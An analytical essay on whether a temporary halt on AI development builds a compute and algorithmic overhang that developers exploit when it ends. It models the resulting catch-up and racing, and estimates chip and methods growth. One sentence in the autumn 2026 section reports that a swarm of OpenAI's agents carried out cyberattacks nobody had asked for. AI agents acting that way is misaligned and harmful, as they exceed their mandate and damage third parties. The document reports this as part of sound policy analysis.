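# Compute overhang and restart races when an AI development halt expires

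## The argument that a temporary halt only postpones the danger

A halt on AI development is a binding, temporary stop or cap on building more capable AI systems, imposed by a legislature, a group of states or a company. Its supporters want time, mostly for research on keeping powerful systems under control and for governments to write rules. Critics who accept that the danger is real have long objected that a temporary halt only postpones it. They argue that chips and the methods for using them keep improving while developers wait. When the halt ends, developers use everything they have saved up, and the world faces the same danger somewhat later, possibly in a worse form.

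The policy writer Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, called it a blunder to halt progress and then resume it "in a worse position later on". According to *contra leicht on ai pauses*, a reply that disagrees with much of an earlier Leicht essay, Leicht thought AI was going well partly because developers have little unused computing power, several of them compete, and liberal democracies control the supply chain. On that view, a halt would give up better-than-average conditions and risk resuming under worse ones.

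### What a halt can restrict, and how it can end

The narrowest halts cover large training runs, in which a developer feeds a model data and adjusts it until it performs well. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, imposed such a halt on itself in November 2026. It delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. It wanted to improve the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches its developers' intentions) and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy.

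A halt on research reaches further than a rule about one large training run, because it stops the experiments through which developers find better methods. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example of how a developer might divide its computing power, with 64% going to research and development on capabilities and 19% to serving customers. A rule about one large training run leaves much of that 64% unrestricted. In a partial version of a research halt, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on the next ones.

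A halt could also cover chip making, though most proposals in 2023 left chips out because the same hardware is used for video games, science and ordinary business. It could instead cover only the release of models. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. A halt on release does not by itself stop a developer from training stronger models and using them in-house.

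A halt can end on a fixed date, when somebody meets a condition such as passing a safety test, or when a legislature repeals it. It can also collapse because one party to a treaty leaves or cheats and the others see no reason to continue alone. Real cases mix these endings. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Anthropic's chief executive puts the company's delay between November and January, which amounts to a date, but Anthropic has also said it would wait longer if necessary, which amounts to a condition. Everyone can plan around a date, but a condition is harder to plan around, and a collapse may surprise even the people who cause it.

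### Compute, FLOP and effective compute

Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI, and also the amount of calculation they perform. Training a model takes a large burst of compute, while running it takes a little for each answer but a great deal in total when there are many users. The same chips can often do both jobs, so developers may be able to use a data centre to serve customers during a halt and switch it to training when the halt ends.

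The unit of calculation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The size of a training run is the number of chips multiplied by the operations each performs per second and by the length of the run in seconds. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for 90 days perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A halt can set a ceiling on the number of FLOP anyone may use to train a model.

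Algorithmic progress is the discovery of methods that reach the same capability with less compute. A developer might find a better way to arrange the model or select its training data. If a new method halves the compute needed for a given level of capability, the effect is the same as doubling the number of chips available to anyone who knows the method. A ceiling in FLOP does not prevent this gain, because developers can find such methods in small experiments and apply them later at full scale.

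Effective compute is compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress since some reference date. Suppose that by the end of a halt developers have four times as many chips of the same quality, and have learned to get the same result with a third of the computation. Their effective compute has grown twelvefold, although no one has trained a larger model. This creates what writers on the subject call an overhang, a gap between the capability developers have and the capability they could quickly reach if the restriction ended.

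### Five premises

The objection is easier to judge as a chain of separate claims.

1. The halt ends abruptly. On one day the limit binds every developer it covers, and on the next it binds none of them. If the authorities raised the limit in steps, developers would have to use their savings in steps as well.

2. Inputs build up while it lasts. Manufacturers go on making better chips, companies go on building data centres, and researchers go on finding better methods. How true this is depends on what the halt restricts and on whether investors keep paying for capacity that nobody may yet use in full.

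3. Developers turn those inputs into capability quickly. Owning the chips is not the same as having the model. Training runs take time, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, so a developer with ten times the compute does not move ten times as fast.

4. A late jump is more dangerous than steady progress. Under steady progress, researchers have some months with each new level of capability, in which they can find faults and fix them before the next level arrives. A jump takes those months away. The premise carries a further assumption, that safety researchers learn much more from strong models than from the weaker ones they have during the halt.

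5. A known end date makes actors prepare to race. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, described the companies' position in September 2026 as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage. The same reasoning applies at the other end of a halt: whoever has the largest data centre ready on the day gains most.

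This last premise can apply even if a halt has no published end date. When a halt binds only some countries, progress in the others sets a deadline. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on slowdowns in general. He said that if American companies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects pull ahead. A lead is the time a rival would need to reach the leading developer's present capability, and Amodei has put this one at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A rival can use the same reasoning to guess roughly when American developers will feel forced to start again.

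### Three conclusions

People draw at least three conclusions from these premises and often shift between them, though simple arithmetic can tell them apart. The first is that a halt adds less safety than its length suggests, the second is that it adds none, and the third is that it leaves the world less safe than it would have been without a halt.

If a halt lasts *H* months and inputs build up at a fraction *b* of the normal rate, developers have *bH* months' worth of unused progress when it ends. They then advance at *k* times the normal speed until they have used it up, which takes *bH*/(*k* − 1) months. From then on, they reach every level of capability (1 − *b*)*H* months later than they would have without the halt. For example, if a halt lasts 12 months, *b* is three quarters and *k* is 4, developers make twelve months' worth of normal progress in a three-month catch-up and end up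 three months behind the old schedule. These numbers are invented, but they show that the word "postpones" conflates how much later a dangerous capability arrives with how long people have with the models that come just before it.

The modest claim that a halt delays the danger by less than its own length requires only that inputs build up during the halt and that developers catch up somewhat afterwards (premises 2 and 3), and neither premise has to hold in full. For example, Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used a forecasting model to estimate the effect of Anthropic's six-week delay while the company's research continues. The median estimate was that the delay pushes dangerous capabilities back by only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The estimated effect of the 14-day waiting period was larger. If Anthropic kept to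 it the whole time AI was taking over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. These figures are medians of wide distributions, from a model of events that have not happened yet. The waiting period plausibly has a larger effect because it applies again with each new model, whereas the six-week delay affects one training run and leaves research free to continue.

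People can accept this conclusion and still support halts. Lifland still recommends stopping AI research and development as soon as possible. Someone who thinks a narrow halt would let AI progress continue in areas it doesn't cover may want a wider one.

The claim that a halt has no net benefit requires much stronger assumptions. In the arithmetic above, *b* has to equal 1, so that inputs build up as fast as they would have without the halt, and the dangerous capability has to lie beyond the stretch that developers cover during the catch-up. A capability within that stretch still arrives late. With *b* at three quarters, a capability that was due in month 6 arrives in month 13 and a half. The months of the halt must also have been worthless for safety, which is the strongest form of the assumption in premise 4. The other way for a halt to have no net benefit is for the dangers of a jump or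 a race to cancel out whatever delay survives, but there is no particular reason to expect the two to be equal.

A halt does net harm only if premise 4 or premise 5 holds and the resulting harm is large. If the harm comes from a jump, premises 1, 2 and 3 must also hold, because together they produce the jump. If it comes from racing, a modest build-up might be enough, because developers who expect a rival to restart at the same time may cut short their safety tests even when there is little stored progress to exploit. In either case, the added danger must outweigh the benefit of the delay. Most versions of the argument omit this comparison and go directly from the plausible claim that inputs would build up to the conclusion that a halt would make things worse.

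### The pause debate of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. By the autumn, critics were arguing that such a pause would backfire, and one of their main reasons was the build-up of hardware. They noted that the computing power a given sum buys had doubled about every two and a half years, a rate that would multiply it by 16 in ten years and by 256 in twenty. If a long pause were lifted all at once, developers could use the whole gain immediately. The critics thought lifting it gradually would help but not solve the problem, because the hardware that developers could legally use would still grow faster than it would have without a pause. They also doubted that politicians would manage an orderly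 schedule.

The critics' other main argument was that safety researchers would have to spend the pause testing their ideas on models no stronger than GPT-4. They thought little of the field's work before 2020, when it had no capable models to study and relied largely on theory. If they were right, a month of halt is worth far less to safety research than a month with a stronger model.

Defenders of a halt replied that delay is its direct effect and the overhang a side effect, and that anyone who expects the overhang to outweigh the delay should estimate both. If dangerous AI would otherwise have arrived before the halt ended, the halt clearly gains time. They also denied that inputs to AI development would keep growing as before, because chip designers, investors and students choosing a career all respond to expected demand, which a halt lowers. Their most interesting reply concerned the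 length of takeoff, the period in which AI systems do a growing share of AI research and so speed up their own improvement. Many people on both sides already expected takeoff to be short. If it would last only a couple of years anyway, an overhang leaves safety researchers less time only if developers use up the overhang within months.

Critics fairly pointed out that demand for chips doesn't come only from training new models, since chip makers also sell to gamers and to companies that run existing models. A cap on the largest training runs would also let nearly all other research continue. It would give smaller companies time to learn what the leaders already know, so more of them would be ready to race when the cap ended.

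The quantitative side of the debate was much weaker. One calculation for a three-year pause multiplied a 64-fold gain from chips by a 64-fold gain from better methods and an 8-fold rise in spending, giving a training run about 32,000 times larger. But the figure for methods repeated the figure for chips, and a doubling every two and a half years makes chips only 2.3 times better after three years. Using 2.3 for both reduces the product to about 42. That is probably too low, since methods have tended to improve faster than chips, but such calculations are weak evidence when changing one assumption can alter the result by a factor of several hundred.

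Other opponents worried instead that a moratorium would become a permanent ban. The more likely that is, the less reason there is to fear a surge in AI development when the halt ends.

### The slowdown debate of autumn 2026

In September 2026, Amodei (2026) revived the question in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks of strong ones, but that this had changed. AI was now speeding up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He proposed slowing down without halting. Within a day, Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed the proposal, as Berkowitz reported, while the investor and former Trump official David Sacks objected that slowing down lets adversaries catch up. Meta's Mark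 Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the White House's terms for the industry as pressing ahead and policing itself. On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a legal speed limit on AI's self-improvement but still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", citing the benefits of AI, the possibility of building it safely and the risk that authoritarian states would get there first. He did not cite an overhang. The next day, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group for which Lifland writes, responded by calling for a pause in AI research and development, followed by negotiations with China on an international slowdown such as the group's own Plan A. If the talks failed and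 China seemed determined to race, American developers would resume, as slowly as they could without losing. The halt would then end with a rival already racing, as the fifth premise describes.

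## What is meant by an overhang

More than a decade before the 2023 debate over pausing AI, writers on AI were using "overhang" to mean computers already powerful enough for a kind of AI that nobody yet knew how to program. The word did not then refer to the effect of a restriction. It now covers several things, and a halt does not affect them all in the same way.

### Hardware that waits for software

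In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) examined an argument, then popular among AI forecasters, that chips would cheaply exceed the processing power of the human brain within a few decades and that software for human-level AI would follow within about twenty years. *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg's (2010) summary of their conference talk, explained that software might take much longer because it depends on rare insights and on experiments that researchers must finish before planning the next ones.

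The summary compares two cases. If hardware is the last requirement to be met, the first human-level AI runs on roughly the largest machine its developers can afford. They have little computing power left for extra copies, and further progress has to wait for more chips. If software comes last, chips have already improved beyond what such an AI needs. Once developers write the program, they can immediately run many copies of it, or faster or bigger versions. Sandberg called this surplus a "hardware overhang" and concluded that if human-level AI arrived late, it would probably arrive abruptly. He mentioned slowing the improvement of chips as a precaution, though he doubted that anyone would want to.

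Later definitions were similar. *Why we need friendly AI* (2014) used "computing overhang" to mean large amounts of cheap computing power on which human-level AIs could be copied until they outnumbered people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed the idea in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 27*, part of an online reading guide to the book, Bostrom thought that faster hardware progress would mean a larger overhang and so a faster transition, which would leave less opportunity to respond and give small projects that care less about safety a better chance. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) also described the opposite case, in which the software arrives while the hardware to run it is still expensive, and powerful AI stays rare for a while.

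Bostrom had suggested that an AI project might suddenly grow by buying far more hardware, or by having its system read the whole internet. Readers raised a good objection to this idea early on, in the discussion under *Superintelligence 6*, another part of the guide. They asked why the developers would not have done both already. If hardware is cheap and helps, a project will use plenty of it long before its system reaches human level. These readers have mostly been right, since developers trained language models on much of the internet's text, and on very large clusters of chips, while the models were still well below human level at most tasks.

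A halt weakens this objection because it gives developers a reason to leave useful hardware unused. In the early argument, an overhang forms only if software turns out to be unexpectedly hard to develop, but a halt can hold back software while hardware improves.

### Capability within quick reach

In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, Stein-Perlman (2023) defined overhang, in the context of halts, as the capability that leading developers could quickly add if they wanted to and the rules allowed it, especially by using more training compute. Stein-Perlman suggested measuring it in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of training compute.

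If *L* is the largest training run so far and *R* is the largest that developers could carry out at short notice, the overhang is log₁₀(*R*/*L*). With a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP and enough chips for a run of 10²⁸ FLOP, the overhang is two orders of magnitude. The formula can also account for better methods if *R* is measured in effective compute. The twelvefold gain in the earlier example is about 1.1 orders of magnitude.

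The size of an overhang depends on what period "quickly" refers to. Within a week, a developer can use only the chips it already has connected. Within a year, it can raise money, buy more chips and finish a data centre. People who don't specify the period may therefore disagree about the size of an overhang even when they agree about the facts.

The unit also doesn't match the definition, since it measures compute, an input to capability, rather than capability itself. Stein-Perlman thinks a run of 10²⁸ FLOP would go better for a developer that had completed one of 10²⁷ a year earlier, though how much better is unknown. If the benefit is large, an overhang of two orders of magnitude in compute would add less capability than its size suggests.

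Heninger (2023), in AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, compared capability under a pause with what it could be "if the pause had never been enacted, or were completely lifted", but these are two different baselines. In the earlier example, inputs build up at three quarters of the normal rate during a 12-month halt. When it ends, developers are 12 months behind where they would have been without it, but they have only nine months' worth of unused progress. The other three months of progress would have come from chips that nobody made and experiments that nobody ran. Lifting the halt does not recover that progress, so it is not part of the overhang. Calling the whole gap between actual capability and the old trend line an overhang assumes that the halt slowed only the use of inputs.

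### Chips, methods and copies

A *training overhang* is a stock of chips and electricity that could support a larger training run than anyone has yet carried out. Such a run needs more than chips. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* lists hardware, algorithms, tools for managing very large runs, and enough very able people working in one place on the same problem. A company that keeps its data centres through a halt but loses its engineers has a smaller training overhang than one would estimate from its chips alone.

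An *algorithmic overhang* consists of methods that researchers have found but never tried at scale. It is much harder to measure than a stock of chips, which an inspector can count, because small experiments may not reliably show how a method will perform in a large run. Stein-Perlman notes that some improvements work, or become the best choice, only at larger scales. Methods are also easier to steal or copy than data centres.

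The clearest example is AI 2040's *Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. According to Davidson (2026) in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, companies may research new algorithms but must publish them, and an international consortium decides which are too dangerous to use. The forbidden methods accumulate in public, so a country that broke the agreement could start using all of them almost at once.

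"Dry tinder" is a recent term for roughly the same thing as an overhang. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, written by one of the plan's authors, applies it to compute that would make progress faster and more dangerous if the deal broke down. Davidson extended the term to software, and also counted the number of separate projects with enough chips and know-how to make a dangerously fast advance. The measure in orders of magnitude leaves out this number, even though an overhang of two orders of magnitude is a different problem when twenty companies hold it than when one does.

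A *running overhang* consists of chips that can run very many copies of a finished model. This is the closest to what Shulman and Sandberg had in mind. It exists because training a model takes far more computation than running it. A reader of *Cruxes for overhang* guessed that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 graphics processors, the chips most used for AI, and that the model could run on about eight. On those figures, the training cluster could run 1,250 copies at once. The reader added that this gap grows with the size of the model. A model three times as large takes about nine times as much computation to train, because developers also train it on more data, but only about three times as much to run.

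*AI could defeat all of us combined* gave a far larger figure for a future system able to do anything a person could do remotely by computer. Whoever trained it could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That estimate is old and rests on assumptions about how much computation such a system would need. Developers could also use the chips for something other than more copies. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* cites Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that a millionfold rise in effective compute might mean 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable.

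Adding the three together would count some hardware twice. A chip can't train a model and run one at the same time, but the same data centre often appears in both the training and the running overhang. Better methods can enlarge either. In Plan A the copies matter most because they can do AI research, and once they do, a running overhang can speed up the discovery of new methods.

### The part that a halt adds

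Some overhang exists even without a halt. If the developer in Larsen and Dean's example stopped serving customers and moved their share of its computing power to capabilities research, it would have about 30% more computing power for that research, or roughly a tenth of an order of magnitude. Developers do not do this, because they need the revenue. A company that suddenly raised a great deal of money could also train a much larger model. Stein-Perlman treats this case separately from halts.

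To find what a halt adds, one has to compare the overhang at its end with the overhang developers would have had without it. This comparison matters most for running overhangs, because their totals are so large. Suppose a halt delays a dangerous model by a year, and the world's stock of chips doubles in that year. When the model arrives, developers can run twice as many copies as they could have a year earlier. The halt is responsible for that doubling, but not for the hundreds of millions of copies that might have been possible anyway. An opponent of halts who cites the full number is attributing to the halt an effect that arises because models take little compute to run.

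### Which restrictions create an overhang

The table applies these distinctions to six restrictions. It shows the direction of change while each restriction lasts, assuming investors do not abandon AI because of it.

| Restriction | Training overhang | Algorithmic overhang | Running overhang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on training runs, chip sales continue | Grows | Grows, unless research stops too | Grows |
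| Ban on release, training continues | Little or none | Little or none | Grows if companies keep building capacity for customers |
| Higher price of chips | Little or none | Small | Little or none |
| Cap in one country only | Grows for that country's developers | Grows for them, partly through methods from abroad | Grows for them if they can still buy chips |
| Cap that never ends | Grows, but nobody may use it | Grows, but nobody may use it | Grows, but nobody may use it |
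| Limits on new methods, chip building continues (Plan A) | Partly used up as chips arrive | Grows | Grows |

The central case is a cap on the size of training runs. Once the cap binds, each additional chip widens the gap between the largest run developers are allowed to carry out and the largest they could. Developers can still run small experiments, so they also accumulate new algorithmic methods. The running overhang grows because more chips will be available to run the first model trained after the cap ends. If the halt also stopped research, the algorithmic part of the overhang would grow much less, and most of the overhang would come from hardware.

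A ban on release has a different effect. Stein-Perlman observes that if developers learn mainly from training, they can keep learning how to build stronger models while selling none. Their capability keeps rising, so they have little or no overhang as defined above. The public, however, sees no new models during the ban and may then get several generations at once. That jump could be large, but it does not show how fast developers will advance afterwards. Companies that built data centres in expectation of customers will also have chips ready to serve the models they withheld.

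Stein-Perlman says the overhang argument clearly fails for policies that make compute more expensive. This seems right as long as the higher price lasts. Developers buy fewer chips but may use every one of them, along with any method they can afford to apply, so they hold little in reserve for later. A tax with a known end date is an exception, because buyers might delay orders until it lapses and manufacturers might stockpile chips to fill them.

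When only one country halts, the size of the overhang depends on whose capability is measured. The halted developers fall behind what they could do, and they can learn from foreign work in the meantime, so their own overhang may grow quickly. If foreign developers reach the frontier and push it forward, the world's best systems are not held back, and the end of the halt mainly lets the home companies catch up with rivals. According to Davidson, Plan A puts the American share of the world's compute before the deal at 80% and China's at 8%. A halt by the United States alone would therefore also hold back the frontier to some extent, because for some time it would idle much of the hardware that could have advanced it. American companies might also move abroad to escape the halt, if the law and the location of their chips allowed.

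If a halt never ended and nobody could evade it, the overhang would grow without limit but would not matter, because an overhang is what developers could do if the rules let them, and the rules never would. But nobody can know in advance that a halt will be permanent and impossible to evade. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* reports one estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within its first ten years. It also cites a median estimate that a competent secret Chinese project could divert about 0.5% of the world's compute. Such a project would use the published methods without waiting for the halt to end. Davidson worries about living with a stock of forbidden algorithms forever, and suggests that trustworthy AI systems might have to enforce the ban.

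## How much computing power and know-how would build up during a halt

The size of the overhang after a halt depends on how fast chips and methods improve while it lasts. The figures for chips are fairly reliable. Most come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates chip sales from company accounts, analysts' reports and press coverage. According to its *AI Chip Sales*, most of these estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. The figures for methods are much less certain, and the choice between them can change the estimated overhang by a factor of twenty.

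### Chips, budgets and training runs

The computing power a dollar buys, the world's stock of chips and the size of the largest training runs have grown at quite different speeds, though people often quote a single growth rate for "compute".

Performance per dollar has grown the slowest. Epoch AI compared the total performance of the AI chips sold each quarter from 2023 to 2025 with what buyers spent on them, and found that performance per dollar improved by about 49% a year, with a 90% range of 36% to 66%. The rate was only 6% a year until the middle of 2024, then performance per dollar roughly doubled within a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Since the early 2010s it has doubled about every two and a half years, or 32% a year, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). This slower trend may be the safer guide to a halt of several years. Part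 of the past improvement came from using shorter, less precise numbers, and chip designers have already gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, so they can't repeat much of that gain.

The stock of chips has grown faster because buyers have also been spending more. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from about 6 times in 2023. Better chips account for a factor of about 1.5 and higher spending for the other 1.7. If sales keep growing at this rate, so will the total stock. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that the stock tripled in 2025, to the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit. Epoch AI also found that the computing power of Nvidia's chips alone has grown about 2.3 times a year since 2019.

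The largest training runs have grown even faster, by about 5 times a year since 2020, with a 90% range of 4 to 6. Developers have run them for longer and have probably given each one a larger share of the world's chips. They could keep raising that share for some time. Grok 4's training run, the largest whose size Epoch AI lists, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At the speed per chip assumed in the opening section, that would occupy about 160,000 chips for 90 days, less than 1% of the 20 million.

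| Input | Growth per year | Growth over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Performance per dollar, since the early 2010s | 1.3 times | 2.3 times |
| Performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.5 times (1.4 to 1.7) | 3.3 times (2.5 to 4.6) |
| Computing power sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 times | 16 times |
| Largest training runs, since 2020 | 5 times (4 to 6) | 125 times (64 to 216) |

The commenter who made the 2023 calculation expected a billion dollars to buy 64 times as much computing power after three years. The commenter reasoned that one of Nvidia's graphics cards ran AI models four times as well as its predecessor, and that Nvidia would release three more generations during the pause, for a gain of 4 × 4 × 4. This assumes that a new generation comes out every year and improves on the last by the same factor, and it counts better performance per card as better performance per dollar.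 The measured trends give a factor of only 2.3 to 3.3.

OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Three years at that rate would multiply it by 64. But most of that growth came from renting more data centres, and a company under a halt might not keep adding more.

### Better methods

Researchers usually infer progress in methods by comparing models. If a new model matches an older one with a third of the compute, they credit the difference to better methods. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that Ho and colleagues (2024) compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of 2.7 each year, with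 a range of 1.8 to 6.3.

Many other estimates are similar. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2 to 6 times a year, and *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives about 3.5. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates between roughly 3 and 4, including a 2025 guess by Amodei.

The highest figure, about 60 times a year, appears in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns for an international halt. The estimate is based on the models that reached each level of capability with less training compute than any before them. "Catch-up" means matching a capability that already exists, not the burst of progress after a halt. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced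 AI, cites estimates from 3 to 60 times a year.

Matching an existing capability is probably much easier than going beyond it, partly because a developer can train a small model on a stronger model's answers. A halt keeps stronger models from appearing, so the lower estimates seem a better guide to what would build up. Even these estimates diverge quickly. Over three years, the same compute becomes 8 times as effective if it improves 2 times a year, and 216 times as effective at 6 times a year.

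### A three-year halt under three designs

This example assumes a three-year halt, with the size of the largest training run on its first day set to 1. It also assumes that the stock of chips grows by a factor of 2.5 each year without restrictions, that methods improve by a factor of 3 each year, and that developers give their largest run the same share of the stock after the halt as before it.

If the halt caps only large training runs, computing power from chips grows by a factor of 2.5³, or about 16, and the efficiency of methods grows by a factor of 3³, or 27. Together, these gains increase effective compute about 420-fold by the end of the halt.

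If the halt also bans capability research, and the ban works perfectly, only the factor of 16 remains. But a perfect ban is unlikely, because companies would still want to make their existing models cheaper to run, and some methods for doing that also make training cheaper. If one year's worth of progress still happened during the three years, the gap would be a factor of about 47.

If the authorities also freeze chip production, the gap stays close to 1. It would probably rise a little at first, because buyers take time to install the chips they have bought. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold the equivalent of 20 million H100s, but if installation takes three months, only about 16 million were running. Installing the rest would increase the running stock by 25%, and the stock would then shrink slowly as chips failed. Under a weaker freeze, in which factories keep making the same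 chips at the same rate, the stock would almost triple.

| What the halt restricts | Growth in chips | Growth in methods | Gap in effective compute | Orders of magnitude | Normal progress stored up | Delay that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | 16 times | 27 times | 420 times | 2.6 | 27 months | 9 months |
| Large runs and capability research | 16 times | None | 16 times | 1.2 | 12 months | 24 months |
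| Large runs, research and chip production | None | None | None | 0 | None | 36 months |

The last two columns compare each design with a world without a halt, in which the largest runs grow fivefold each year and methods improve threefold, so effective compute grows 15-fold. (*From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives a more cautious tenfold.) At 15-fold a year, a 420-fold gain takes about 27 months. In the terms of the opening section, *b* is about three quarters, and once developers have used up the gap, they are nine months behind where they would have been without a halt. On these figures, the critics of 2023 were right that most of the delay from a cap on large runs alone disappears after the cap ends.

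The nine-month delay could disappear entirely. Over three years, the old trend would have multiplied the size of the largest run by 125, which is eight times the growth in the stock of chips. A developer in a hurry could close that gap by moving chips over from other work, because one run uses so little of the stock. The developer would have to find the money and take the chips away from paying customers, and it may not be possible to use so many chips on one model at once.

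The 420-fold gap also assumes that nobody uses the better methods before the halt ends. If the halt only sets a ceiling in FLOP, developers can keep training new models at the ceiling with each improved method, so capability would rise throughout the halt. By the end, developers would already have used the factor of 27 from better methods, leaving a factor of 16 for the final jump.

Authorities could prevent the rise by lowering the ceiling as methods improve. *The Closing Window* argues that they must do so if developers could train a catastrophically dangerous model below the ceiling. Lowering it threefold a year would hold capability roughly steady, but the whole 420-fold gap would then remain when the halt ended.

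The capacity to run finished models may grow faster than raw computing power. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a November 2026 finding that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, against 2.6 times for raw computing power. Agents depend heavily on a chip's memory and its connections to other chips, which measures of raw computing power leave out. If both rates held for three years, the capacity to run agents would grow almost a hundredfold and raw computing power about 18-fold. One year is a short record, but it suggests that a halt could enlarge the running overhang more than the training overhang.

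### Whether companies would keep buying chips

The factor of 16 for chips is based on the assumption that companies keep raising their spending by about 70% a year throughout the halt. AI Impacts doubted such assumptions because AI is one of the main markets for graphics processors and the only market for TPUs, Google's own AI chips.

A halt would directly remove only part of the demand for AI chips. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its computing power for research and training and the rest to serve customers. At the end of that year, the five leading American developers together used the equivalent of about 6 million H100s, or roughly 38% of the 16 million in operation. If the other four divided their computing power as OpenAI did, research and training used about a fifth of the world's AI chips. A cap on large training runs would free far fewer chips, because most of OpenAI's research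 computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

Customers would probably use any computing power that a halt freed up. Chips are already scarce, mainly because the makers of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory inside AI chips, can't keep up with demand. The hourly price of renting a chip had risen about 30% by May 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that demand for running models was growing much faster than capacity, and Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts that the shortage will be worst for the long tasks that agents perform. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

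It is much less clear that demand would keep growing at the old rate for three years. Customers have increased their spending largely because models keep getting better, especially at programming and at working as agents, and a halt would stop or slow that improvement. Spending on AI chips and data centres was also already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026 and taking up most of the operating profits of the largest cloud companies. If it kept growing by 70% a year, it would reach almost $5 trillion a year by the end of a three-year halt. It is hard to see who would pay that unless AI had greatly enlarged the economy, which is less likely if the models stop improving.

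If spending instead stays flat and performance per dollar keeps improving by 49% a year, the stock grows about 5-fold in three years. If spending halves at once, it grows about 3-fold. These estimates assume that the stock grew 2.5-fold in the past year, which means three fifths of it is less than a year old. Each further year of flat spending adds that amount multiplied by the cumulative improvement in performance per dollar. With flat spending, the gap under a cap on large runs is about 140 instead of 420, and with a ban on research as well it is about 5 instead of 16.

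For a three-year halt, flat spending seems more plausible than continued growth. Investors' views matter less for a short halt, because they have already committed much of the money. The largest data centres take about two years to build. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to hold the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, more than twice as many as the largest site now known. A halt of six or twelve months would probably end before a fall in orders had much effect on the stock of computing power.

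Lower chip prices would also offset some of the effect of lower demand. Nvidia earns a high margin on its chips, so it could cut prices if buyers became scarce, and the same budget would then buy more chips. Google, which gets its TPUs at close to the cost of making them, obtains more than twice the average performance per dollar from its TPU v6e. Manufacturers could also switch some production away from AI during a halt and back again when it ended, because they have other customers. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures nearly all leading AI chips, also makes smartphone chips, and the companies that supply AI memory also sell to makers of phones, cars and game consoles.

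### How far better methods depend on large training runs

The factor of 27 for methods is the weakest number in the example. It is based on the assumption that progress continues at the usual rate when nobody is allowed to do a larger run. Research since 2025 gives good reason to doubt this.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They took a small Transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, and undid its improvements one at a time to see how much more compute it needed to reach the same result. Together with the change from the LSTM, an older type of network, the improvements they tested made training only 7.9 times as efficient. Adding published estimates for changes they had not tested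 brought the total to about 76, leaving a factor of almost 300 unaccounted for.

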